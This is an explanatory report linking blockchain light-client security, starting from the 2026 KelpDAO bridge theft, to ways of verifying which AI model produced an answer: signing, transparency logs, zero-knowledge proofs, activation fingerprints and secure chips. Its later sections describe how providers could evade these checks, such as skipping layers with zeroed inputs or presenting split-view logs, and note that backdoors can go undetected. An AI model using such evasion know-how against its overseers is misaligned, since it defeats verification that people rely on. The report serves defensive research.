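On 18 April 2026, thieves stole tokens worth about $292 million from a bridge belonging to KelpDAO, a project that issues the token rsETH. The bridge used LayerZero, a system for sending messages between blockchains. Each application on LayerZero chooses one or more verifiers, services that read the sending chain and sign the messages they find there. KelpDAO's bridge required only one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the system.

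The verifier got its information from servers it assumed were honest, instead of checking validators' signatures as a light client would. According to the incident report by LayerZero (2026), the attackers took control of two of these servers and cut the verifier off from its other sources. The servers then gave false data to the verifier and true data to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so the monitoring showed nothing unusual. The verifier signed a message stating that somebody had locked 116,500 rsETH on the sending chain. No such transaction had taken place, but the contract on Ethereum accepted the signature and released that amount to the attackers.

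LayerZero found no evidence that anyone had stolen the verifier's signing keys. The contract on Ethereum correctly confirmed that the signature was genuine, which was all it was supposed to check. OpenZeppelin, a security company, also found no sign of a bug in the contracts. It noted that audits of such code usually don't cover how a project sets up outside services, or what happens if an attacker takes them over.

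A light client would not have accepted the invented transaction from the two servers without a header signed by enough of the sending chain's validators. The signature that reached Ethereum proved only that LayerZero's verifier had made the statement. An AI auditor who relied on records from a developer's own servers could likewise sign a false statement in good faith.

KelpDAO and LayerZero disagreed about who was to blame. The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed the loss on KelpDAO's decision to use a single verifier, against LayerZero's recommendations. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default. According to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Disputes LayerZero's Account of the $290 Million Exploit*, KelpDAO also denied that LayerZero had ever specifically warned it about the setup, although the two teams had been in contact since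 January 2024.

KelpDAO later published screenshots of messages in which, it said, a LayerZero employee approved the arrangement. *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, by yyctrader, also reports KelpDAO's argument that the break-in happened on LayerZero's infrastructure and that LayerZero's monitoring missed it. KelpDAO cited public data showing that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active application contracts relied on a single verifier, so its choice was not unusual.

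LayerZero maintained that KelpDAO had originally required two verifiers and then reduced the number to one. According to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed*, a researcher known as Banteg could not establish which setup came first, but noted that LayerZero's default was the setup it had criticised. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reported that in May LayerZero apologised for its communication and admitted it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. LayerZero has since refused to be an application's only verifier. It also began work on a system that compares its verifier's view of a chain with those of independent observers and raises an alert if they differ.

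### Named signers instead of headers

KelpDAO could not simply have switched to a standard light client, because the sending chain, Unichain, is an optimistic rollup. Optimistic rollups treat new states as valid unless somebody proves fraud within a fixed time, typically seven days. Evans wrote in March 2025 that optimistic rollups such as Base and Arbitrum had no light client, and neither did Solana, another large blockchain. A client could wait out the seven days, but few users would accept the delay.

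Anyone who re-executes a rollup's transactions can find out much sooner whether they are valid. Everyone else must take that person's word or wait. IBC's attestation client suits this situation because it relies on a fixed group of signers, called attestors, to approve packets. The client's creator chooses the attestors and how many of them must sign. When a user sends a packet, each attestor reads the sending chain and signs a statement about what that chain contains.

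Cosmos built several safeguards into this client. The client counts each attestor only once, and nobody can reuse a signature on one type of statement for another type. To show that a packet never arrived, the attestors must explicitly state that its place in the chain's state is empty, not just leave it off a list. The client also freezes if it receives properly signed statements that give different timestamps for the same block height. But it cannot detect a false statement that a quorum signs consistently.

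Attestors who re-execute the transactions can refuse to sign an invalid state change that a Tendermint light client would not notice. But users have to trust that the attestors do this work, and a small group of attestors usually has neither large deposits at stake nor thousands of members to help keep it honest.

Requiring more signatures makes messages harder to forge but easier to block. With $n$ signers and a threshold of $k$, an attacker needs to control $k$ of them to forge a message and $n - k + 1$ to block one by refusing to sign. Evans mentions Wormhole, a bridge that requires 13 of 19 signers, so 13 dishonest signers could forge a message and 7 could block one. An application can also combine an attestation client with other checks and require all of them to succeed. This makes forgery harder, but it lets any one of the providers block messages.

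These numbers are meaningful only if the signers fail independently. If all 19 got their data from the same server, an attacker who controlled that server could feed them all false data, and the client would count 19 genuine signatures. After the KelpDAO theft, LayerZero began requiring its verifier to use several data sources with different operators, hosting services and locations.

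## What would take the place of the chain for an AI model?

It doesn't matter who delivers a light client's data, because many parties have already checked the chain and signed the result. Usually, no such group has checked an AI developer's statements. Nobody seems to have published a part-by-part comparison of a light client and an AI model, so the one below has no literature to support it.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes the closest design to a light client for AI, which checks a model running on somebody else's computers. In one example, a hospital workstation sends data to a cloud server and gets back a diagnosis, along with a short commitment to all the activations that produced it. The workstation has the model's weights but not enough computing power to run the model, so it picks a few activations and recomputes only those. This "light verifier" checks some of the server's arithmetic,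 whereas a blockchain light client mostly checks signatures.

| Part of a blockchain | Nearest counterpart for an AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| State root | Commitment to the weights | A single weight has no meaning by itself |
| Block | Training step, or customer request | Requests do not build on each other |
| Transition rule | Optimiser step, or forward pass | Often secret, and hard to repeat exactly |
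| Relayer | The developer, its interface, or the model itself | Nobody else can deliver the data |
| Validators | Nobody at present | The company that runs the model also checks it |
| Finality proof | Nobody provides one at present | The developer can change versions at any time |

### Where the comparison holds

A hash of a model's files fixes every weight, just as a state root fixes every value in a chain's state. A standard described in an Ethereum Improvement Proposal would create a public registry on a blockchain, where each model would have an identifier tied to hashes of its weights and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers).

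But individual entries are far more useful on a blockchain than in a model. If a Merkle proof shows that Ana's account holds 100 tokens, we know whether she can pay. People learn nothing they want to know from a proof that the seven-billionth weight of a model is 0.013, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights together. Its behaviour can also change while the weights and their hash stay the same, for example when a developer places new instructions before every user's prompt.

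A training step resembles a block quite closely. The optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts the weights, starts from the current weights $W_t$ and a batch of examples $B_t$. In the simplest version, it computes

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, g(W_t, B_t)$$

where $g$ is the direction in which the model's error on the batch grows fastest and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Every step starts from the result of the previous one, so a training run forms a chain, and a ledger could in principle record it step by step.

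A customer's request, by contrast, doesn't change the model's weights. The provider does a forward pass, running the prompt through the model's layers to get an answer. Two customers can send the same prompt in either order without any conflict. Bitcoin needed an agreed order of payments to stop people from spending a coin twice, and most of its design serves that purpose. A ledger of requests could leave out that part of the design. It would mainly be needed to establish which weights the provider was using at the time.

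### Why outsiders can't just repeat the computation

Ethereum's full nodes follow the same public rules, run the same transactions and arrive at exactly the same state. Outsiders can't repeat the computation like this for most leading AI models, because the developer keeps the weights secret, and usually much of the training data and code too. Even outsiders who had all of it might not get exactly the same numbers, because rounding can differ between computers.

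Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts on the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of chip or on how many requests it is handling at once. The differences are usually tiny, but they are enough to produce different hashes on two machines that both ran the computation as claimed.

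Validators who voted on hashes of such results would therefore need identical hardware and software, or special code that fixes the order of every addition. They could instead compare the numbers themselves and allow a small difference, as *TensorCommitments* does with a set tolerance for each recomputed value. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for ordinary rounding differences, so a dishonest provider may be able to hide small changes within it.

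### One company in every role

If one relayer withholds a packet on a blockchain, another can deliver it. With a secret model, only the developer has the data, so nobody else can supply a bad test run that the developer leaves out. A model that describes its own reasoning also acts as a kind of relayer for its internal state, but it provides no proof linking the description to its activations.

Nobody does for AI models what validators do for a blockchain. The company that trains a model usually also runs it, and it writes the report on its tests. Outside auditors see some models, but they do not re-execute the developer's work and sign every result. A blockchain with a single validator would have the same weakness, since that validator could sign false results.

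*VeriLLM* (2025) describes an exception for networks in which many independent computers run models for customers. The computer that handles a request commits its intermediate values to a Merkle tree and puts the root on a blockchain. Other computers then check the work with a light form of rerunning that takes about 1% as much computation as the original run. According to *VeriLLM*, this is secure as long as at least one verifier is honest. But verifiers need the model's weights to rerun it, so the method suits open models much better than secret ones.

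AI models also lack the finality of a blockchain. A developer can update a model, undo the update, or serve several variants under one name, and customers can't tell which one they are getting. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) found no existing system that lets a user verify the whole path from training data to answer.

This also makes equivocation harder to prove. On a blockchain, two signed headers for the same height are evidence of cheating. But even if two customers learned that a developer had served them different weights on the same day, that wouldn't prove cheating, because the developer might be testing an update on some users. It would be evidence only if the developer had signed a more specific promise, such as a promise to use one set of weights under a certain model name for all of March.

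Activations are harder still to record, since providers normally discard them once the model has answered. If a model has 100 layers and each layer passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers per word, the activations take up 2 megabytes per word, or 2 gigabytes for a 1,000-word answer. A 32-byte commitment to these numbers would take little space to store, but the provider would have to make it while handling the request. Afterwards, the provider could only run the request again, and rounding differences might change the numbers.

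A commitment is also of little use if nobody can get the data behind it. Some platforms already record AI training on blockchains, but Allen and colleagues found that much of the data, such as training sets and checkpoints, appears to be stored elsewhere, often where users cannot access it. Those users are in the same position as a light client that has a block's header when nobody will provide the rest of the block.

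### Signing a model

Developers have borrowed a partial substitute for a ledger from software security. It protects people who download open models from hubs such as Hugging Face. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of attacks on these hubs. Researchers had found over a hundred cases of malware on Hugging Face, and 1,681 leaked access tokens that could have let attackers upload models in other people's names.

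To sign a model, the developer lists the hash of every file in a manifest and signs the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature for the whole list because a model's weights, configuration files and tokenizer (the part that splits text into pieces) could become mismatched if they were signed separately. The user checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. The Coalition also recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between.

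A developer could also build a Merkle tree over the weights. Take a model of one terabyte, cut into pieces of one megabyte:

$$\frac{10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^{6} \text{ bytes}} = 10^{6} \text{ pieces} \leq 2^{20}$$

The tree needs 20 levels, so proving that one piece belongs to the model takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. An auditor could check one layer against the published root without downloading the rest of the model.

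The software that Meiklejohn and colleagues released uses a simpler method for large files. It splits each file into chunks of one gigabyte by default, hashes each chunk, and then hashes the list of hashes. To check one chunk of the same terabyte, an auditor would need the other 999 hashes, or about 32 kilobytes. That is still small, but with one-megabyte chunks the list would grow to 32 megabytes.

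Hashing takes most of the time. A one-terabyte file took 800 seconds to hash on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and 4,151 seconds to save to disk. The largest model that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-405B, came to 2.3 terabytes with all its files and took 32 minutes to hash. The signature added about half a second.

The Coalition also wants developers to sign statements about a model, such as its score on a test, in the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Users decide whose statements to accept and trust a signer less if a statement turns out to be false. This can work well for open models, since anyone can repeat the test. If the model is secret, people might never discover that a statement is false, and its signer would keep a good reputation.

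### Transparency logs

A signature doesn't reveal what else the same key has signed. A developer, or a thief with its key, could sign a special version of a model for one customer without anybody else finding out. Website security had a similar problem. A website presents each connecting browser with a certificate, a signed statement about which public key belongs to the site. Companies called certificate authorities issue them, and browsers used to accept any certificate from an approved authority. After somebody hacked one authority, DigiNotar, in 2011, engineers created Certificate Transparency.

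Certificate Transparency relies on public logs that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the current rules. A certificate authority submits a new certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp. Browsers can refuse certificates without one, which gives authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. The log does not check whether a certificate is legitimate, but a website's owner can search it for certificates in the site's name and will recognise any they never ordered.

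A log has to give two kinds of proof. The first, an inclusion proof, shows that an entry is in the log. It is an ordinary Merkle proof and stays small even for very large logs. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes logging the actions of AI agents in this way, cites an earlier result that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries since the last time somebody looked. Suppose a log had three entries when an auditor saved its root and has seven now. Write $h_1$ for the hash of the first entry and so on, $h_{12}$ for the combined hash of the first two, and $h_{567}$ for the combined hash of the last three. The two roots are

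$$\text{old root} = H(h_{12}, h_3)$$

$$\text{new root} = H\big(H(h_{12}, H(h_3, h_4)),\; h_{567}\big)$$

The log sends the auditor $h_{12}$, $h_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{567}$. The auditor computes the old root from the first two and compares it with the saved one, then computes the new root from all four. Both calculations use the same $h_{12}$ and $h_3$, so if both roots match, the first three entries cannot have changed. The number of hashes grows very slowly here too, and 21 are always enough for a log with a million entries.

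Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, adapted this pattern, and Meiklejohn and colleagues apply it to models. The publisher creates a temporary key and logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the key to the account and typically expires after about ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash, sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, Rekor, and receives an inclusion proof to publish with the model. The publisher can then delete the key, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

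A user who downloads the model can check that its signature is in the log and that everyone else is getting the same version. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that the publisher can also watch the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

### Witnesses against split views

Inclusion and consistency proofs don't prevent equivocation. Suppose a developer runs its own log and keeps two copies. The regulator's copy contains the hash of the model that passed the safety tests, and the customers' copy contains a different hash. Each copy has its own root and is append-only, so all its proofs are valid. The regulator and customers would discover this deception, called a split view, only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view can escape their audits, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

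One remedy is to have independent witnesses sign the log's roots. A log regularly publishes a checkpoint containing its name, the number of entries and the current root. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and requires a consistency proof before signing a new one. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, a witness's signature means that, at the stated time, the checkpoint's root was the root of the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen. Users check for a quorum of these signatures before they rely on an inclusion proof. Since the signatures come with the checkpoint, this works even for a user whose internet connection an attacker controls.

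A single witness isn't enough. As a contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, another logging project, explained, its signature shows only that nobody presented a split view to that witness. The quorum has to be large enough that two conflicting views can't each collect one. With $N$ witnesses and a quorum of $k$, any two quorums have at least

$$2k - N$$

members in common, and honest witnesses never sign both views. With 15 witnesses and a quorum of 10, a developer would need at least 5 dishonest witnesses to show two different logs. With a quorum of 7 it would need none, because it could show one view to 7 of them and the other view to 7 more.

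transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a working network of this kind, in which trusted custodians around the world have installed 15 small devices. The devices all come from one team, TrustFabric, so a flaw in their design could affect every one of them. transparency.dev wants other organisations to run witnesses too. Sigstore plans to make witnessing part of its own log. When it released a new version, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* said the feature would follow soon.

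Witnesses do only part of a validator's work. They confirm that nobody has rewritten the log, but they don't check what the entries contain. Ethereum's full nodes would reject a block that created tokens out of nothing, whereas a witness would sign a checkpoint covering a mislabelled model or a file of random numbers. Somebody else has to examine the entries, and for secret models it is unclear who could.

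### Who signs and logs models in 2026

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Users check these signatures against a certificate downloaded from NVIDIA, so the check doesn't depend on a public log. Meta's Llama 3.1 is one of the models with a "signed" badge. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the files came from Meta.

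As of 29 April 2026, IBM was also signing the Granite models it released, including those for language, vision and speech, according to IBM's *Granite*. IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental, and its instructions use Sigstore's method with temporary keys. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that every signature made this way goes into the public log, so nobody can make one and then hide it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software also accepts signatures made with ordinary keys, which users check without the log.

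Google has tested a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload a model as usual, and the hub signs it with their account and logs the signature in Sigstore. If large hubs made this standard, far more models would have signatures. Hugging Face has long offered signing as an option, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 2% of its models used it.

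People can download all of these models. The strongest models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are available only through an interface, and their releases don't come with a public hash of the weights. Publishing one would be easy, but customers couldn't do much with it, because they receive only the model's answers and have no file to hash. A browser, by contrast, receives a website's certificate on every visit and can check that exact certificate against a log.

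### Escrow and a later reveal

A logged hash doesn't show which model is running. Even if an auditor asked for random pieces of the weights and checked each one with a 640-byte proof, the provider could supply them from an untouched copy on disk while another model answered customers. Evidence about the running model has to come from the computation or the hardware.

One proposal would let outsiders check the model after a delay. The developer would include a hash in the name of every version it deploys, and run the model so that the same input always produces the same output. It would record its safety tests inside a protected part of a chip, which signs the complete transcripts. It would also give a copy of the deployed model to a third party, to be held in escrow until an agreed condition is met. The condition might be that public models already pose more of every risk the developer tracks,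 so releasing this one would add little danger.

After the release, anyone could hash the weights, compare the result with the published name and repeat the safety tests. Customers could also rerun prompts they had saved. Suppose the provider had secretly used a smaller model for 1% of requests. The chance that 300 randomly chosen answers include none from the smaller model is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

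so the customers would very probably have at least one such answer, and a long answer from a different model is unlikely to match word for word. They would need to have saved everything that affected the output, including any hidden instructions the provider had placed before their prompts and the random numbers it had used to choose words. The provider would have to disclose these or commit to them at the time.

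Escrow could deter a company that expects to be around when the model is released from escrow, but a company in financial trouble might not worry about being caught in five years. Escrow would do much less for a customer or regulator who has to decide today, since the condition for release might take years to meet. The stored copy would also attract thieves.

The reveal would not show how the developer made the model either. The weights don't include a list of the training data, and a record of that data on a blockchain is only the developer's statement about it. Allen and colleagues add that even people who have the weights have no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted during training. A developer could log a model with a backdoor when training finished, serve that same model for years and release it on schedule, and every hash would match.

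## Can a provider prove which model produced an answer?

A published hash identifies the model a provider claims to be running, but showing that this model produced a particular answer requires evidence about the computation. The provider can prove mathematically that the computation was correct, record a fingerprint of the activations for someone with the weights to check, or run the model on a chip that signs a statement about what it ran. These methods differ in what the verifier needs to have and whom they need to trust.

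### Proving a forward pass

To prove a forward pass, the provider writes it as a circuit of additions and multiplications, as zkBridge's relayers do for signature checks, and commits to every number in it. For each gate, let $e_i$ be the difference between the committed result and the correct one. The proof system doesn't check the gates one at a time. It multiplies each difference by a random number $r_i$ and checks that

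$$r_1 e_1 + r_2 e_2 + \dots + r_n e_n = 0$$

The sum is zero if every gate is correct. If any gate is wrong, the sum is almost certainly not zero, as long as the provider didn't know the random numbers when it made its commitment. A verifier can confirm the sum from a short proof, without seeing the numbers or adding up billions of terms. The verifier needs only the prompt, the answer, the proof and the commitment to the weights.

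These circuits work with whole numbers, but AI models use floating-point numbers, which a chip rounds after almost every operation. Older systems such as zkLLM therefore prove an integer approximation of the model, in which a weight of 0.337 might become 337. Even with this approximation, they are slow. *TensorCommitments* reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove an answer that Llama-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, had produced in about 10 seconds.

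The approximation can also prevent an honest provider from proving the answer it gave. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and sometimes two candidates have almost equal scores. The real model may pick one and the integer version the other, after which the two answers diverge. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that these failed proofs also leak information, because the failures depend on the hidden activations. Even if only one honest proof in a million failed, someone who sent a million prompts could learn something from the pattern.

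Song calls an earlier system, FlashProve, the most efficient of this type. It can handle a model with 400 billion weights, but per graphics processor, proving takes around 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to run the same text through the model once.

### Spot checks on the real computation

Song's own design, published in November 2026, proves a claim about the floating-point computation that the provider uses. It checks only a random sample to keep this practical.

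The provider first publishes a model ID, which commits it to the weights, their number format, any hidden instructions placed before users' prompts, and a secret key that fixes the randomness in the choice of tokens. A one-time proof shows that the model ID is properly formed. The model ID serves as the state root. Because it covers more than a hash of the weights would, the provider needs a new model ID if it rewrites the hidden instructions.

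An answer then goes through these steps:

1. The customer sends a prompt with a fresh random number, which stops the provider from reusing an old answer and its proof.
2. The model answers as usual, while extra software records the numbers going into and out of its main operations.
3. The provider puts this computation trace into a Merkle tree and commits to the root.
4. A hash of the commitment, the prompt and the visible answer determines which parts of the computation to check. The provider therefore can't change the answer after learning which parts come up.
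5. For each selected part, the proof system recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and the committed weights, and checks that the recorded output is close enough.

All the checks take place inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the customer doesn't see the weights, activations or hidden instructions.

Song defines "close enough" by deriving a tolerance for each part from stated limits on how much each operation may round. Every check starts from the recorded inputs, not from the result of a previous check, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, the checks wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results.

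The limits hold only if the provider's software rounds finely enough. With the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, some operations rounded more coarsely than the limits allow. In one test, 2,268 of 3,024 results exceeded the limits, by a factor of up to 31. An honest provider using these settings could not have proved which model produced its answers. Correcting the settings slowed the model by 1.2% to 2.7%.

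### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong and the proof covers $k$ randomly chosen parts. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k$$

If half the computation is wrong, checking one sample has a 1 in 2 chance of missing the error, and checking ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Song uses 105 samples, which reduces the chance to $2^{-105}$.

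That many are necessary because the provider can work out the selection for itself. If it doesn't like the result, it can change a random number in its commitment and get a different selection, and it can repeat this until all the samples happen to land on correct parts. Song allows for $2^{64}$ such attempts, or about 18 billion billion, over the whole life of the service. The chance that any of them succeeds is then at most

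$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

which is about one in 2.2 trillion. The design aims for a total error of at most $2^{-40}$, and the remaining half of this allowance covers failures elsewhere in the proof.

The proof takes 315 samples, 105 from each of three pools. One pool covers reading the input, another covers generating the answer, and the third covers the choice of each token. Song separates them because generation can be a small share of the total work. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, it accounts for about 5%. If the pools were combined, a provider could generate the entire answer with a cheaper model and only about 5% of the combined pool would be wrong.

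The guarantee applies only at or above the threshold. Song acknowledges that, at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or take just under half of the tokens from another model, on every answer without breaking the guarantee. The samples would still catch most cheating on this scale. But by the same formula, a provider that made all $2^{64}$ attempts could expect to get one proof accepted with about a third of a pool's computation wrong.

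Song chose the default threshold with common ways of saving money in mind, most of which affect far more than half of the computation. Using a different model makes nearly every part of the computation wrong. In Song's tests, storing each weight in four bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, put 68% of the computation out of tolerance, even before counting effects on later parts. A provider could offer a stricter guarantee by lowering the threshold to 10%, but this would take 2,073 samples and make the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

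### Cheating that passes the checks

Because each check covers only a small part of the computation, a provider can try to make every part look correct even when the full computation is wrong. Song found one such trick during testing. A provider skips half the layers and records zeros as the inputs to their operations. Any weight multiplied by zero gives zero, so the recorded outputs are correct for those inputs. This saved 38% of the computation and left only about 0.01% of it looking wrong.

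In response, Song changed the accounting so that a part also counts as wrong if the parts that feed into it are wrong, up to three levels back. The prototype that uses all 315 samples goes back only one level. A more elaborate trick, which blanks out the earlier text from some layer onwards, still evades the three-level rule. Song estimates that this trick could avoid 92% of the work on that text in an 80-layer model. Song does not try to prevent it, arguing that a provider would use it only to defeat these checks. Nobody has measured how much worse the trick would make the answers.

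Long prompts give the provider another opportunity to skip computation. When a model writes a token, it assigns a weight to every earlier token, and many of these weights are so small that ignoring them changes the result by less than ordinary rounding does. For a text of 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew in advance which tokens to ignore could skip 33% to 37% of the computation and stay within the tolerance. These figures are upper limits, since a real provider would have to guess. Song wants each provider to publish its own figure for different lengths of text.

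### How long the proofs take

Song tested the full method on Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

| | Original prover | Newer prover |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 315 | 153 |
| Time to generate the answer | 3.84 seconds | 5.54 seconds |
| Time to make the proof | 3,878 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 150 MB | 8.4 MB |
| Time to check the proof | 12.0 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

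The two columns are not directly comparable because the newer prover ran on a more powerful graphics card and takes only 51 samples per pool. It needs fewer samples because the customer or an auditor supplies an unpredictable number after the provider has committed to its computation, which makes it much harder for the provider to keep retrying. The guarantee is still weaker, allowing for about a billion attempts and a failure rate of one in a million.

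Song also reports checking an 8.4 MB proof in 10.1 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a phone. But that proof covered a small test circuit with 64 rows. The fast checking program cannot yet handle the proof of a complete answer, so for now customers would have to wait about 11 seconds.

The newer prover still needs about 103 times as long as the model takes to answer. Song therefore suggests that providers commit to every computation but prove only a random 1% of them, which would roughly double the computing needed. If a provider used the wrong model for 1,000 answers, the chance that none of them came up for proof would be

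$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

This would work well against routine cheating. A customer who cares about one particular answer would usually have no proof of it.

Nobody has yet used the method on a model close to the size of the leading ones. Song made a proof for a model with 4 billion weights, but with only six samples, and the proof for a 30-billion-weight model covered just a component and disclosed some of the weights. The newer prover needs 100 GB of memory for the 600-million-weight model. A computer has checked many of the mathematical arguments behind the design, but not that the software follows them exactly. The newer prover still lacks a complete proof that it leaks nothing, and the design does not yet hide every kind of model architecture.

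In the most realistic test, Song gave the verifier one honest proof and 13 dishonest ones, which involved altered weights, skipped layers, shortened prompts, changed hidden instructions and similar tricks. The verifier accepted only the honest proof, even though this test used far fewer samples than the full method.

### Faster tests for open models

Anchuri and colleagues also commit to the trace and check a sample of it, but they leave out the zero-knowledge proof. The client holds a commitment to the model's weights. The server sends its answer with a commitment to all the activations, and the client picks a random unit in the last layer. The server then reveals that unit's activation $a_j$, the activations $a_i$ of the units feeding into it, and the weights $w_{ij}$ of the connections between them, each with a Merkle proof. The client checks that

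$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

where $\phi$ is the small extra step that each unit applies to its sum. Next it picks one of the units that fed into the first, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single units at random places in the model. This worked poorly because two related models compute almost the same things in their early layers and differ mainly in the late ones. A path, by contrast, always passes through the late layers and ends at the prompt, which the server cannot change.

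For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. Checking took about 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB.

In return, the client gets a weaker guarantee. The test is designed to catch a server that runs a different model and submits that model's real activations. When Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version, every path they tested showed a difference. They also tried to forge activations that would fit the committed weights but support a different output, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

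A server that cheats more carefully, by falsifying only one unit in a layer of $N$ units, might escape detection, because a random path passes through that unit with probability $1/N$. In a layer of 4,096 units, a client would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of detecting the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem. They argue that the test is still useful where customers make many requests, or where a provider caught cheating faces a heavy penalty.

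The test also reveals the weights on each path. A customer who made enough requests could collect the whole model, so a company that keeps its weights secret could not offer the test to the public in this form.

Anchuri and colleagues describe another protocol, for a client that can ask two servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree, the client asks both for their results at the midpoint of the computation, then repeats this on the half that contains the first disagreement. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The client then has to check only one step to find out which server is wrong. Some optimistic rollups settle disputes in the same way.

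The hospital workstation in *TensorCommitments* checks a few activations too, using published weights. For Llama-2-13B, the extra work took the server 98.6 milliseconds, about 1% of the time it took to generate the answer, and took the workstation 12 milliseconds. The method mostly checks the layers where tampering affects the output most. It also checks some layers at random, because a dishonest provider who knew which layers these were could tamper with the others.

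In tests, the method caught about 96% of attacks. It relies on a one-time setup in which someone generates secret random numbers and must then destroy them. Anyone who kept a copy could open a commitment to false values. A group of hospitals might be able to agree on someone to run the setup, but they could still use only models with published weights.

### Fingerprints of activations

A verifier who has the weights and a graphics processor can also rerun the model and compare the results. This takes less time than generating the answer, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished answer in a single pass.

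*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a fingerprint of a model's activations that takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Storing all the activations would be impractical, so the provider encodes only the largest ones near the end of the model. The verifier reruns the model on the prompt and answer, then checks whether its own activations fit the fingerprint, allowing for some rounding differences between hardware.

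In its own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms. In tests by *TensorCommitments*, which proposes a rival method, *TOPLOC*'s fingerprints caught about 83% of attacks. They tended to miss tampering in early layers that had little effect on the final activations.

Fingerprints are already in practical use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of many independently owned computers, whose owners might not run the model faithfully. Each computer therefore had to submit *TOPLOC* fingerprints with its work. Validators checked these up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated the text, and could save more time by checking only a random selection. Owners earned rewards for valid work and were penalized for invalid work. Because they didn't know which pieces the validators would check,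 they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

Everyone in that project could have the weights. Customers of a model with secret weights cannot check a fingerprint themselves, and an auditor who checks it for them needs the weights, the customer's prompt and the provider's hidden instructions. Giving an auditor that access might be acceptable if the auditor is a government body that already has access to the model, but customers would have to take the auditor's word for the result.

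Customers can test a service without any help by statistically comparing its answers with samples known to come from the right model. According to Song, such tests fail when the provider uses another model for 20% or fewer of requests.

### Chips that sign what they run

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter what is inside. It can also produce an attestation of the program it is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the procedure. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The chip hashes the program, an operation known as measuring it, and signs the hash together with the nonce:

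$$\text{attestation} = \text{Sign}\big(H(\text{program}),\ \text{nonce}\big)$$

The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent, and compares the hash with the expected value. The nonce stops the provider from presenting an old attestation.

To identify a model, the measured program also has to hash the weights when it loads them and reject any that don't match the expected hash. Someone the customer trusts must read the program and confirm that it does this. Otherwise, the chip could correctly sign the hash of a program that lets the provider swap models.

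Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the protection must cover these too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combined system in which Intel's processor and NVIDIA's graphics processors each produce an attestation and the connections between them carry only encrypted data. The verifier checks both attestations, which together cover the weights, prompts, activations and answers the whole time they are in use.

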